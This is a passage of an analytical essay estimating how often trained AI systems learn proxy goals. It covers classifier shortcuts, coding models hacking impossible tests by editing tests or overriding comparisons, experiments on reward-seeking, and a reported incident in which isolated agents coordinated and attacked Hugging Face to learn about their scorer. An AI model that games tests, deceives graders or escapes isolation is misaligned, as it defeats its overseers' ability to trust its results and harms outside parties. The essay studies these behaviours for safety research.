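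*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT still scores 9.5% on HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, compared with 84.6% on MNLI. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model to discount them raised the score on those HANS pairs to 54%, but results varied widely between three training runs.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, ran similar tests on Llama-2-7B, a language model roughly sixty times the size of BERT. When they trained it further on data in which word overlap always came with the label "implies", its accuracy on the HANS pairs that break this rule fell towards zero. Model-written data without this deliberate bias did not consistently lower that accuracy. So pretraining on a large amount of text did not prevent the model from learning the shortcut when the training set was one-sided enough.

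In some tasks, shortcuts barely matter. *Belief-Sim* (2026) uses language models to predict how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation. Removing a suspected shortcut changed almost none of the predictions when only the final layer had been tuned, and at most 11% of them when the full model had been tuned.

Leading chatbots still pick up accidental cues. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the answer. They built a program that writes prompts, keeps the features of those that get the worst replies, and repeats. For Haiku 4.5, 52% of the final prompts produced an unwarranted contradiction, against 9% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5. These figures show that the failures exist, but not how often users would see them, because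 the program was searching for them.

### Whether a shortcut counts as a proxy goal

Classifiers arguably belong in the reference class because the same process seems to produce their shortcuts and agents' proxy goals. Several rules fit the training data, and the network's built-in biases determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues describe the two failures as similar. Citing research on shortcuts, they expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features or on features the network is biased towards. Adding training examples that distinguish the intended rule or goal from the proxy helps in both cases.

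A lack of ability also does not seem to fully explain BERT's failure on HANS. Earlier work found that BERT could make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues infer that BERT probably had the information it needed, but that MNLI did not make clear how to use it. Similarly, the CoinRun agent had the skills to reach the coin but ran past it.

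The main objection is that a classifier does not pursue anything over time. It labels one input and stops, and its answer normally has no effect on the next input. The CoinRun agent seemed to have a goal because it kept getting past obstacles on its way to the end of the level, and a classifier does nothing comparable.

Langosco and colleagues turn their test for goal-directed behaviour into a comparison of two probabilities, where τ is a record of what an agent did:

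- p_agt(τ), the probability of that record if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards;
- p_dev(τ), its probability if the agent is a mechanism following some fixed rule, averaged over possible rules.

The behaviour counts as goal-directed if, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). A long journey around changing obstacles can strongly favour the agent explanation, but a single label provides little evidence either way. A system rewarded for detecting word overlap and a simple rule that checks for overlap would both answer "implies", so the result depends mostly on how probable each explanation seemed beforehand.

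They also argue that capability and goal failures are hard to separate in *supervised learning*, where classifiers train on labelled answers. An agent's capability roughly corresponds to understanding how its surroundings work, and its goal to what it treats as rewarding. A classifier has no such division, so one that calls a cat an elephant can be described either as bad at recognising cats or as good at recognising textures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a shortcut *reward function*, from other cases, in which it learns a shortcut *policy*. An agent that has learned the wrong reward function may find a new route when someone blocks the old one, whereas an agent following a fixed habit would not.

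If BERT had a goal by Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition because it checked for overlap very well, then almost any consistent error would count as a goal, including a habit of mistaking sevens for ones. Chatbots are a harder case because, as Murray and colleagues note, their training examples show that a behaviour should sometimes occur but rarely specify where it should stop, so even the intended rule is unclear. A chatbot that takes many actions in a row can also do more than mislabel one input when it relies on a mistaken cue.

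Classifiers are best treated as evidence about which features networks learn, not about how often agents learn wrong goals. They show that networks often adopt whatever rule the training data makes easy, that a few counterexamples may not prevent this, and that the rule may depend on something people would not notice. This is relevant to an agent that uses a similar network to process images or text. But to have a proxy goal, the agent must also come to pursue the feature, and classifiers give almost no evidence of how often that happens. Suppose an agent's network favours the wrong feature with probability 60%, and that a proxy goal can arise only in that way. The probability of a proxy goal is then 6% if favouring the feature leads to pursuing it one time in ten, and 54% if it does so nine times in ten.

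## Language models that exploit their reward or tests

A language model that writes and runs code comes closer to pursuing a goal than a classifier does, because it can work on a single task for hours and change its approach when something fails. These models are hard to place in a reference class for a different reason: when one cheats on a task, cheating may be exactly what its training rewarded.

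### How training can reward cheating

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, lists web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as pretraining data. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant. This stage usually includes reinforcement learning, in which an automatic *grader* scores the model's attempts at tasks.

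Graders for coding tasks often run *unit tests*, small programs that give the new code an input and check its output. Passing the tests is good evidence that the code works, but a model can also pass by editing the tests, by recognising a particular test and returning the expected answer, or by changing how the program compares two values so that they always count as equal. In 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that some models it tested had altered the clock function that the scoring program relied on. If the grader doesn't detect a trick like this during training, the model gets full marks and becomes more likely to use the trick again.

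### Hacking rates on impossible tasks

On an ordinary task, someone has to read the code to tell a legitimate pass from a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making the tasks impossible. It takes programming tasks from two standard collections and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. Code that follows the description fails, so any pass counts as a hack.

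One collection contains 349 repairs to large existing programs, and the models worked on these with tools such as a command line and a text editor. The other contains 103 tasks that each involve writing a single function, mostly without tools. Each task came in two versions, one with a single altered test and one with tests that contradicted each other. The models were always instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone. Under the strict instructions, they also had to stop and point out any flawed test, and not shape the code to pass it.

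The rates for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, varied enormously:

| Task | Tests | Instructions | Tasks hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function | One altered | Strict | 2.9% |
| Write a function | Contradictory | Loose | 92% |
| Write a function | Contradictory | Strict | 1% |
| Repair a program | One altered | Strict | 76% |
| Repair a program | Contradictory | Loose | 66% |
| Repair a program | Contradictory | Strict | 54% |
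| Repair a program | Contradictory | Strict, with a way to stop | 9% |

The "way to stop" was a set phrase that the model could submit to end the run and hand the task to a human. It also reduced the hacking rate of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Models hacked more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty does not explain the high rates.

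Later models still hack impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when instructed not to. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%, possibly by chance.

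GPT-5 has no single hacking rate, so anyone who puts these models into a reference class has to say which tasks and instructions they mean.

### Whether a hack counts as a proxy case

The CoinRun agent's reward was correctly specified, but the agent missed it by running past the coin. A model that hacks a coding task during training usually receives full reward. Both are proxy cases when judged by what the designers intended, but only the CoinRun agent failed by the training reward.

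In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They compare such a model to the CoinRun agent and the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals, since all three can produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons.

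Whether a hack is also goal misgeneralization depends on whether the model's graders ever rewarded hacks during training. ImpossibleBench only records what models do and gives them no reward, so a model whose graders rewarded hacks could get the same results as one whose graders didn't. Developers rarely publish enough about their graders to show whether they rewarded hacks, so outsiders often can't tell which hacking models belong in a base rate restricted to correct rewards.

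Another reason to treat the goal of pleasing the grader differently from other proxies is that it may be harder to train away. In the maze games, the mouse learned to go to the cheese once enough training levels had the cheese away from the corner. Højmark and colleagues argue that the equivalent remedy may fail for reward-seeking. A model that aims to please the grader earns the same score as one that aims to do the task when the grader is right, and a higher score when the grader is wrong. The situations that separate the two goals are therefore those in which the grader is wrong, and adding more of them to training would strengthen the proxy. Choosing tasks by regret wouldn't help either, because regret is a shortfall in reward and a model that predicts its grader well has almost none.

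Raising α, the share of separating situations in training, made the proxy less common in the mazes but should make it more common in models that exploit their reward or tests. Someone who pools the two kinds of case and then uses α to adjust the estimate for a new system could easily adjust it in the wrong direction.

### Three explanations for the same hack

All of this assumes that a hack reflects a goal. A model might hack because it has a goal of scoring well, because it learned a habit in certain tasks, or because its instructions were unclear. These explanations make different predictions:

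- A goal of scoring well predicts that the model's behaviour will change when it receives new information about what the grader rewards, even if the task stays the same.
- A habit predicts that the same trick will appear on tasks that resemble the training tasks, including ones where it earns nothing, and will become rarer on unfamiliar tasks.
- Unclear instructions predict that the hacking will mostly stop once the instructions say what to do when the tests and the description disagree.

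Unclear instructions probably explain most of GPT-5's hacks on the function tasks, where stricter wording cut its hacking rate from 92% to 1%. A human programmer who found a test that contradicted the description might also guess that the test showed what the client wanted. But even with the strict wording, o3's rate was 33% on the same tasks, and GPT-5's was 54% on the repair tasks. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also reports that o3 often hacked when it was told not to.

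The difference between repairs and functions is some evidence that models hack out of habit. Zhong and colleagues found that models generally hacked more when they had tools, and suspect that this is because most of the models' post-training used tools. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model, edited the tests in more than 79% of their hacks, while OpenAI models such as GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Preventing edits to the tests was particularly effective at reducing hacking by Claude Opus 4.1, which suggests that it seldom switched to another method. A model with a firm goal of passing the tests would be more likely to try one.

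The best evidence for a goal of scoring well comes from Højmark and colleagues, because they changed what a model believed about its grader and held the task constant. They did not put the grader's preferences in the instructions, since models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test and behave accordingly. Instead, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some behaviour *f* and another authority, such as the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies do *f*:

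gap = R(grader prefers *f*, leadership prefers not-*f*) − R(grader prefers not-*f*, leadership prefers *f*)

R is the rate of *f* in each copy. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the leadership.

The documents must give the two authorities conflicting wishes because a model may infer one authority's wishes from another's. In early experiments with documents about only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that EU law required it, apparently because it inferred that the leadership would support the law. Højmark and colleagues then checked the two-authority version on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short coding tasks, this version identified the right authority each time.

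The experiments used versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking its promise to be honest with a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents portrayed the grader as rewarding task completion and 9% of the time when they portrayed it as rewarding honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to follow the grader on harmless matters of style also rose during training, though not equally in every set. Comparisons between authorities other than the grader changed little, so a general increase in responsiveness to the documents does not explain the trend.

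The task was the same in both conditions, so a simple habit would not produce a gap of 78 points. Unclear instructions would not produce one either. These results are therefore good evidence that o3 had come to seek the grader's approval in this kind of task. They do not show whether it sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The released model also had further training. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model *on a given type of task*. A model might follow its grader in coding but ignore it in conversation.

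### What else changes when a model learns to hack

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average in the ordinary version, and by 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to hack. The preferences tested had nothing to do with the hacks, so the second version had learned something broader than a narrow habit of hacking.

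Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid studied the wider effects of reward hacking in November 2025. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, training on overt reward hacking made misaligned behaviour more common on prompts unlike those in training. The proposed explanation is that the model comes to treat getting the grader's approval and doing the task as separate targets. *Inoculation prompting*, in which the developers' instructions during training permit the hack, partly prevents the misaligned behaviour from spreading. Two models could therefore perform the same hack for the same reward and still turn out differently, depending on whether they had learned that the developers did not want the hack. Coding cases by the hacks alone would put both models in the same category.

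### The motives in the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence that didn't come from a designed experiment. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning for a METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

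The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how they were being scored. An AI system sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack around the hour when the most agents joined. It found that 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought it was often unclear which of the two motives an agent had. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning often does not closely match what it then does.

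The agents' behaviour supports the finding more strongly than the labels do. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They did not just submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the flag alone would have been enough, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to use deception to pass one. A goal of scoring well, combined with a mistaken belief about the scorer, would lead to this behaviour, but a habit of grabbing the answer would not.

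Several agents risked or ended their own runs to collect information for the others, which an agent seeking only its own score would not do. Some of them already regarded their own score as lost, but others wrote about helping their peers. Unclear instructions explain little of the attack, because the agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task. The set-up may still have contributed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the report noted that the agents were told to hack something, and that an estimated 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into in the required way. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it is unclear whether faulty reward or misgeneralization caused it.

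### Why a rate per attempt is not a rate per model

Almost all of these percentages are shares of attempts, but a prior for a new model requires the share of separately trained models that turned out to have the goal. Under strict instructions, GPT-5 hacked about 265 of the 349 repair tasks with one altered test, and 3 of the 103 function tasks. The pooled rate is 59%, but it would be much lower if the benchmark contained more function tasks and fewer repair tasks. It also describes only one model, and even if GPT-5 had hacked every task, that would not show that the next model would do the same.

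Counting the models that exploit their tests requires a rule for when a model qualifies. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-4.1 produced only 13 hacks on the repair tasks with contradictory tests, while GPT-5 hacked more than half of those tasks. A rule of "hacked at least once" would count both models. A rule of "hacks more than half the time" would count GPT-5 on the repair tasks but not on the function tasks under strict instructions. The eight models tested came from three developers, and models from the same developer probably share much of their training.

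Repeated attempts by one model at the same task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Zhong and colleagues usually let a model submit up to ten solutions per task, with feedback after each failure. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, the average hacking rate was 33% with a single submission and 38% with several. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of hacking, ten would raise the rate to 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98%. The actual increase was small because the outcome depends heavily on the combination of model and task, which stays the same across submissions.

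Rates from everyday use depend on how often a model has an opportunity to hack. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that it worked around safety checks or broken permission systems in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, apparently to finish the user's task. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 37.5% for Mythos Preview on impossible problems, because the two figures concern different models and different behaviour, and most everyday responses give a model no reason to work around anything. If a safety check or broken permission system got in the way in one response in 5,000, a model that worked around half of these obstacles would do so in only 0.01% of its responses. The low figure helps estimate how often users will see the behaviour, but it is little help in predicting what the model would do when an obstacle appears.

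The 700 attackers in the Hugging Face incident amount to one or two cases in a reference class of trained models. Most were copies of a single internal model, and Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names. The copies also read one another's messages and took on work that other copies assigned, so their decisions to join were not independent. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, though they were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

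## Natural selection and human motives

Natural selection produced billions of people who mostly care about things other than spreading their genes, and many writers on AI risk treat this as evidence about what training will produce. But these billions of people, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, may count as very few cases.

### The argument from evolution

An inherited variant becomes more common if animals that carry it leave more surviving offspring, or help relatives who share it to do so. *Inclusive genetic fitness* is roughly an individual's success in spreading its genes in both ways. Selection favoured traits that raised fitness, yet people want food, sex and status for their own sake, and many use contraception.

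Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use human evolution to distinguish what a process optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in because somebody designed it that way, but it doesn't search for ways to keep water in. Plants don't search either, since they follow rules that selection has already picked out. A human brain does search, comparing possible plans and picking those that score well by its own standards. Hubinger and colleagues call selection the *base optimizer* and the brain a *mesa-optimizer*, after a Greek word for "below". The brain's standards only had to produce fit behaviour in the ancestral environment, so when people follow them to do something new, such as deciding not to have children, the result can be very bad for fitness.

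When human evolution is compared to AI training, fitness corresponds to the training reward. Contraception separates fitness from sexual desire, because it lets people satisfy that desire without having children. Nothing corresponds to the intended goal, because nobody designed humans. The case can therefore be evidence about whether a system comes to pursue what its training rewarded, but not about how often designers choose the wrong reward.

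Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist, but they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) relies on it more heavily. Soares expects an AI system's abilities to leap forward at some point and its good behaviour to fail to carry over. In his central analogy, apes ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about fitness. Humans became able to pursue fitness deliberately, but this did not make them want to. They still eat because they are hungry, and they invented condoms.

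Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream, and that the preferences of a mature AI will be just as hard to predict. They call the AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025). An objection can refute this claim without refuting Hubinger and colleagues' claim.

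### Why a proxy can serve fitness better

It is tempting to see human desires as a botched attempt at making people want fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to doubt this. They simulated agents that learn during their lifetimes from a built-in reward, and searched for the reward that produced the highest fitness. In symbols, they looked for

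r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn at random from some set, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average. One candidate is to reward the agent for fitness itself. The best reward can't do worse than this candidate, but it might do better.

In one simulation, a bird searched a three-by-three grid for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The bird couldn't see the worm until it reached it, and after being eaten, the worm reappeared in one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird planned its moves with a model of the world that ignored where it had already looked. Singh and colleagues considered rewards that combined eating with novelty, which meant taking an action the bird had not recently taken in the same place.

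| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model kept predicting food where it had found some before. It did far worse than a bird that moved at random. The best reward weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, which kept the bird exploring.

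In the other simulation, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward scored being hungry with a box open slightly higher than other hungry states, so the agent practised opening boxes long before this produced any food. Some rewards made agents keep the boxes open even more of the time, but those agents neglected to eat, so the proxy helped only when it was rewarded by the right amount.

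Singh and colleagues also cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, and that valuing eating and sex helps only an agent without that understanding.

A proxy may therefore be the best solution available to a limited learner, and human desires may have been very good proxies for a long time. This supports the argument from evolution in one respect, because it gives a reason to expect proxies even from a process that selects efficiently. But the reason weakens as the learner improves, because a system that understands its situation well gains less from a substitute goal. The simulations also scored agents only in the kinds of environment for which the rewards were chosen, so they don't show what happens to such an agent when conditions change. The agents also didn't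 develop a goal that conflicted with their reward. The reward itself differed from fitness, and Singh and colleagues had deliberately allowed for that difference.

### Old systems in a new world, or new systems

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that people today are not ancestral humans moved to a new environment. Each person starts learning from scratch, and the brain keeps learning throughout life from rewards and prediction errors. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had stopped learning before the coin moved. The closest match to modern humans would be a new network trained from the start on levels with the coin somewhere else, and if it behaved differently from the original agent, that would not count as misgeneralization.

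Some human motives come from the environment our ancestors evolved in. Genes build the circuits that make sugar pleasant and pain unpleasant, and those circuits have changed little since people were hunter-gatherers. If we count the genome, with the rewards it builds in, as the trained product, then modern life is a new situation for it.

This reply works, but it changes which part of AI development the comparison describes. The genome is now like a reward function and a learning program that developers chose because they gave good results in earlier runs. Running them in a new environment could certainly go wrong. But developers usually worry about a network whose weights they have trained, and the human case has no close counterpart to that. Pope describes evolution as a two-level process in which the inner learner takes billions of steps for each step of the outer process and then dies.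 He thinks no sensible developer would train an AI that way.

He concludes that human evolution is no evidence that AI systems will misgeneralize, and compares citing it to worrying about car safety because a company run by "insane space clowns" used landmines as hubcaps. Once we know why those cars exploded, we can't learn anything from them about other manufacturers' cars. That is right if two-level training is the only way to get the mismatch. CoinRun shows that it isn't, because an ordinary network with one level of training also ended up following a proxy. The evidence that mismatches can happen in AI therefore comes from CoinRun rather than from human evolution.

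### What a genome can specify

Selection can act on behaviour only through genes. Barnett and colleagues point out that the genome contains none of what an organism learns during its life, whereas *gradient descent*, the usual method for training a network, adjusts every parameter directly. They compare selection to tuning a program that then trains a network. If the network's quirks were hard to predict from the aim of the tuning, that would be unsurprising, and it would be weak evidence about a network that somebody trains directly.

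The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, each of which can take four values, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. Not all of the model's 810 gigabytes is useful information, but much of the genome is repetitive too.

Our ancestors also had no concept of a gene, and it is hard to see how DNA could have made them want genetic fitness when no human brain had yet represented it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* contrasts this with language models, which must learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in training. A model can know what honesty is without caring about it, but the concept is at least available for its motives to form around. If the genome could never have specified fitness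 as a goal, the absence of that goal from human minds is weak evidence about goals that training could specify.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this but draw the opposite conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, argues that people are sometimes honest and kind partly because the genome is small. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. A few genes can't encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, so making people actually friendly was a simple way to make them look friendly. A network trained by gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need for this shortcut. It can produce friendly text without being friendly, much as someone could learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

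They also think that rerunning evolution from the level of the jellyfish would almost certainly not produce human values again. Lions also evolved under natural selection, and they routinely kill other lions' cubs.

This is a reasonable argument against expecting AI systems to become kind in the way humans did. But it makes the human case harder to use for estimating how often AI systems learn proxy goals. If natural selection and gradient descent differ so much that kindness may not carry over, the tendency to acquire proxies may not carry over either. Yudkowsky and Soares advise care with biological analogies, and their argument depends on claims about gradient descent, which need evidence from trained networks.

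A related disagreement is about how much natural selection and AI training each guide their results. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI between a pessimist and an optimist, the optimist argues that selection is a very sparse signal, since it depends on how many copies of a gene survive and leaves open how an animal should achieve this. The optimist adds that developers can specify billions of outputs in detail, which restricts the solutions much more. The pessimist answers that developers then apply reinforcement learning to the result, and that humans, like AI systems in training, behaved well in their original environment.

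Detailed feedback helps only if it distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. The CoinRun agent received feedback on millions of moves, but it did not distinguish them. Still, a developer who suspects a particular proxy can add training examples that rule it out, whereas no one does this in natural selection.

### Whether fitness was the target

Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not itself a target. Peppered moths illustrate the point. When soot blackened English trees, birds found pale moths more easily and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, the change reversed. Suppose a fraction p of the moths are dark, and that dark and pale moths leave w_d and w_p surviving offspring on average. Ignoring the details of inheritance, the dark fraction in the next generation is

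p′ = p·w_d / (p·w_d + (1 − p)·w_p).

If 10% of the moths are dark, and dark moths have fitness w_d = 1.2 while pale moths have w_p = 1, the next generation is about 11.8% dark. By definition, the colour that is spreading has the higher fitness. The formula is the same whether the process is described as selection for fitness throughout or as selection for dark wings and then for pale ones.

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that humans can be described as a case of getting what the process selected for. We say that farmers breed cows for milk, though we could insist that the cows are "really" being bred for fitness, since cows that give more milk leave more calves. By the same standard, selection favoured humans who found mates, gathered food, made allies and avoided disease, and people still do all of these things.

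Contraception also looks like weaker evidence on this view. A desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a human infant dies without years of care. Selection must also have favoured a desire to look after children, which most people still have.

The trouble is that the same move can remove almost any proxy goal. One could say that the CoinRun agent, by going right, also did what its training had selected it to do. The developers would still be unhappy, because they wanted the coin. They can say so in advance, and this fixes which description counts. Evolution has no developer to appeal to. Whether humans go into a base rate as a failure or a success therefore depends on a choice of description, and I see no fact about biology that would settle it. (Sotala's objection has less force against someone who only wants to show that a simple measure of success need not become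 a goal, since fitness is such a measure on either description.)

The descriptions bear on whether the outcome was predictable. The optimist thinks that aliens who studied early humans could have foreseen that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun, not gene frequencies, and the pessimist agrees that sane aliens could have. If they are right, the human case supports the weaker claim that motives can't be inferred from the training reward more than it supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that motives are practically impossible to predict. Predicting a taste for sweetness is easier than predicting a taste for ice cream, though, and for an AI system the details might matter.

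### How well people still serve fitness

Some critics deny that there is much mismatch to explain, because humans are so numerous. South Korea is known for its low birth rate, yet it had about 230,000 births in 2023. That is roughly the number of chimpanzees alive, according to *There Are Many Threats to Humanity*, an opinion piece distributed by the campaign group Population Connection. Humans together weigh six times as much as all wild mammals, according to the same piece. If the aim was to make many copies of human genes, the desires that led to farming and medicine have served it very well.

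Recent birth rates support the opposite conclusion. The Atlantic's *Should You Be Having More Babies* gives the US rate as 1.6 births per woman, against the 2.1 needed to replace the population. If that rate continued without migration, each generation would be about 76% as large as the one before, and the fourth generation from now would be about 34% as large as today's.

Neither kind of figure measures quite the right thing, because selection depends mostly on differences within a population. If everyone had half as many children, the population would shrink, but no gene would become more common relative to another. If one person could raise four children but chooses to have one, that person's genes do become less common relative to those of neighbours who have more. Even when the birth rate is low, some parents may have more descendants in the long run by investing more in each child,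 but testing that would require counting descendants over several generations.

Individual choices are better evidence about motives. A healthy man could often easily father dozens of children through sperm donation, but very few men try. Someone who mainly wanted to spread his genes would be eager to do it. Soares makes a similar point by imagining an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves the same reproductive function better. Most people would refuse, for reasons unrelated to how many grandchildren they expected. *The Standard Analogy* describes a more extreme case, in which people could move their minds to computers. Parents would presumably still love children who no longer had any DNA.

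People do not maximise fitness, though they have been good at increasing it. The two sides disagree about how bad a similar result would be for AI. Many people strongly want children, and an AI that cared about people as strongly might treat them well most of the time. Soares thinks such an AI would still produce a bad future, because a powerful system finds ways to satisfy its other desires at the expense of its care for people. Sperm donation and contraception show how new options can widen the once hard-to-notice gap between what people want and what increases their fitness. But the human population grew enormously while technology was creating new options, so more power does not always make a proxy diverge from the original measure.

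Whether humans count as a failure depends on the criterion, as it did for the mouse that usually reached the cheese. They fail if a system must pursue exactly what training rewarded, but they are perhaps a partial success if caring about something close to it is enough.

### One case or many

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* calls human evolution "our only example" of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. By that description, the reference class has one member. Eight billion people don't make it larger, because they share nearly all their genes and one evolutionary history. This makes them more like repeated runs of one trained agent than separately trained agents.

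How far a single case shifts an estimate depends on what one believed before. If humans count as one fully relevant failure, someone who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would raise their estimate from 50% to 67%. Someone whose earlier view was equivalent to having seen one failure in 20 cases would raise theirs from 5% to about 9.5% (2 in 21). Both figures depend on the case being fully relevant and being a failure, which are the two assumptions disputed above.

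The reference class grows if it includes other animals. Biologists call it an *evolutionary trap* when a cue that used to guide an animal well now leads it to harm. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea, but near a lit road they may crawl inland. Mayflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, and sometimes lay their eggs on asphalt, which reflects light in a similar way. These species evolved in different circumstances, so they are more independent of one another than two groups of people are.

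But widening the class to include traps adds cases without the feature that made humans interesting, which is their ability to plan and to understand the process that shaped them. The hatchling seems to be following a poor guide to the sea, as the Pong agent followed a poor guide to the ball, and neither mistake requires a wrong goal. Animals caught in traps are more like image classifiers that rely on shortcuts than like a person who understands reproduction and decides against it. It is also hard to tell how often traps occur, because biologists write about the animals that a new road or light has misled. A frequency would require a list of all the species that met such a change, including those that coped.

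The human case shows at least that a process can select for success on one measure and produce a capable agent that wants other things, even after the agent has learned what the measure is. This refutes the view that optimising for a result automatically creates a desire for it. The optimist in the dialogue already calls that view "a really dumb idea", and the general argument against it, that several goals can fit the same training, does not depend on biology. Someone who accepts that argument learns little more from evolution, and any estimate of how often trained AI systems learn proxy goals still has to come from other evidence.

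## Selective breeding and learning within a human lifetime

Some critics of the evolution argument accept that biology can tell us about AI training, but think natural selection is the wrong part of biology to use. They propose using either selective breeding, in which people decide which animals have offspring, or the learning that each person does between birth and adulthood. Both suggest that training produces the intended goal more often than the evolution argument implies.

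### Breeding for friendliness

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy. If people bred humans for friendliness and *corrigibility* (roughly, willingness to accept correction), he thinks those humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of things humans do now. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

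He calls this conclusion "much more tentative" than the one people draw from natural selection, and offers little argument for it. In the same post, he says there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. So he uses breeding to argue against confidence in failure, without predicting success.

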